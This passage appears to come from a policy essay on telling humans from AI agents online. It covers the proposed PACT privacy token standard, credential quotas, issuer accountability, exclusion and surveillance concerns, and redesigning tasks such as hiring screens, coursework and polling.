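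A quota limits how much each user can do, as arXiv's cap does for authors, but it works only if users can't easily get more accounts. Cloudflare, Firefox, Chrome and Microsoft Edge are backing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which aims to solve that problem for the whole web (Tarre, 2026, *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*).

In PACT, a company that already knows the user, perhaps through a paid subscription or a verified phone number, vouches for them. The browser exchanges this endorsement for a credential with a hidden counter. Websites can raise or lower the counter depending on how the visitor behaves, but can't read it or track the visitor. An agent can use its owner's credential, and its activity then counts against the owner's limit. PACT is still a design, with early draft specifications from July 2026.

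Mozilla argues that a subscription is a good basis for a limit because it costs an attacker as much as it costs anyone else. Porcelli sees the same fact as a weakness, since an attacker can buy whatever a user can. They are worried about different attackers. The price will probably deter someone who needs 100,000 subscriptions to flood a website, but probably not someone who needs five to vote five times. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that such limits work only to the extent that people can't resell or share the underlying credential.

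PACT could also fail silently. To protect users, it hides which company vouched for them, so a website that suffers abuse can't easily tell which company is vouching carelessly. Mozilla proposes adding up encrypted reports to give each company a score without identifying anyone. The website would then have something like a detection figure for each company, as long as it recognises abuse when it happens.

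### Exclusion, surveillance and dependence on issuers

A credential excludes anyone who can't get one. Porcelli accepts that an EU wallet scheme would keep out people from other countries and those without a suitable device. Adler and colleagues reply that several issuers could use different evidence, such as government documents, biometrics or social ties. PACT would let visitors without an endorsement solve a CAPTCHA or create an account instead. This would exclude fewer honest people, but an agent can take the same route, so the screen is no harder to pass than those alternatives.

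Blind signatures answer part of the surveillance objection by keeping an issuer from learning which websites somebody visits, but they don't hide the enrolment. Under Porcelli's scheme, a government that ran the issuer would know who held tokens and how often they asked for more, and could cut someone off by revoking their identity data. In May 2025, Indonesia suspended the biometric scheme World after public complaints and considered ordering it to delete iris data from 500,000 scans, while Kenya told it to delete biometric data, according to Biometric Update. The Institute for National Strategic Studies warns that an authoritarian government could use such a system to track people across borders.

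A few companies also tend to run most checks like these. In US states that require websites to verify visitors' ages, one provider serves more than 60% of the sites that do so, according to research cited by Porcelli. More issuers would reduce that dependence, but each new one gives a person another set of tokens, and a single careless issuer can let machines into every website that trusts it. A website that wants one vote per person therefore has good reason to trust very few issuers, and those issuers become gatekeepers.

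### Changing the task

Some institutions can drop the screen because they don't need to know whether AI was involved. A website operator worried about overload can limit requests from all visitors, human or automated. A client who needs working code can test it.

Freelancer.com, the website that Galdin and Silbert studied, gave applicants its own AI tool for writing proposals. Cover letters lost their value as a screen, but hiring and completion rates held up, probably because clients could judge the finished job and still had prices and past ratings to go by. Galdin and Silbert did not test this, but an employer who wants to sort applicants again could pay a few of them to do a small piece of the real work with any tools they would normally use.

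A university can do something similar if a course aims to teach students to produce good work with AI. The grade then measures the student and the tool together. That would be reasonable for a course in marketing analysis, say, but not for one that certifies that a nurse can calculate a dose unaided.

Setting tasks that AI can't yet do is less promising because it repeats the history of CAPTCHAs. A university that redesigns a task this way has created a new screen and should run seeded tests on it.

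Pollsters have fewer options. They want to know what people think, so even a well-written answer from an agent is useless. Recruiting people through random telephone numbers or postal addresses would protect pollsters better, but it costs more than using an online panel.
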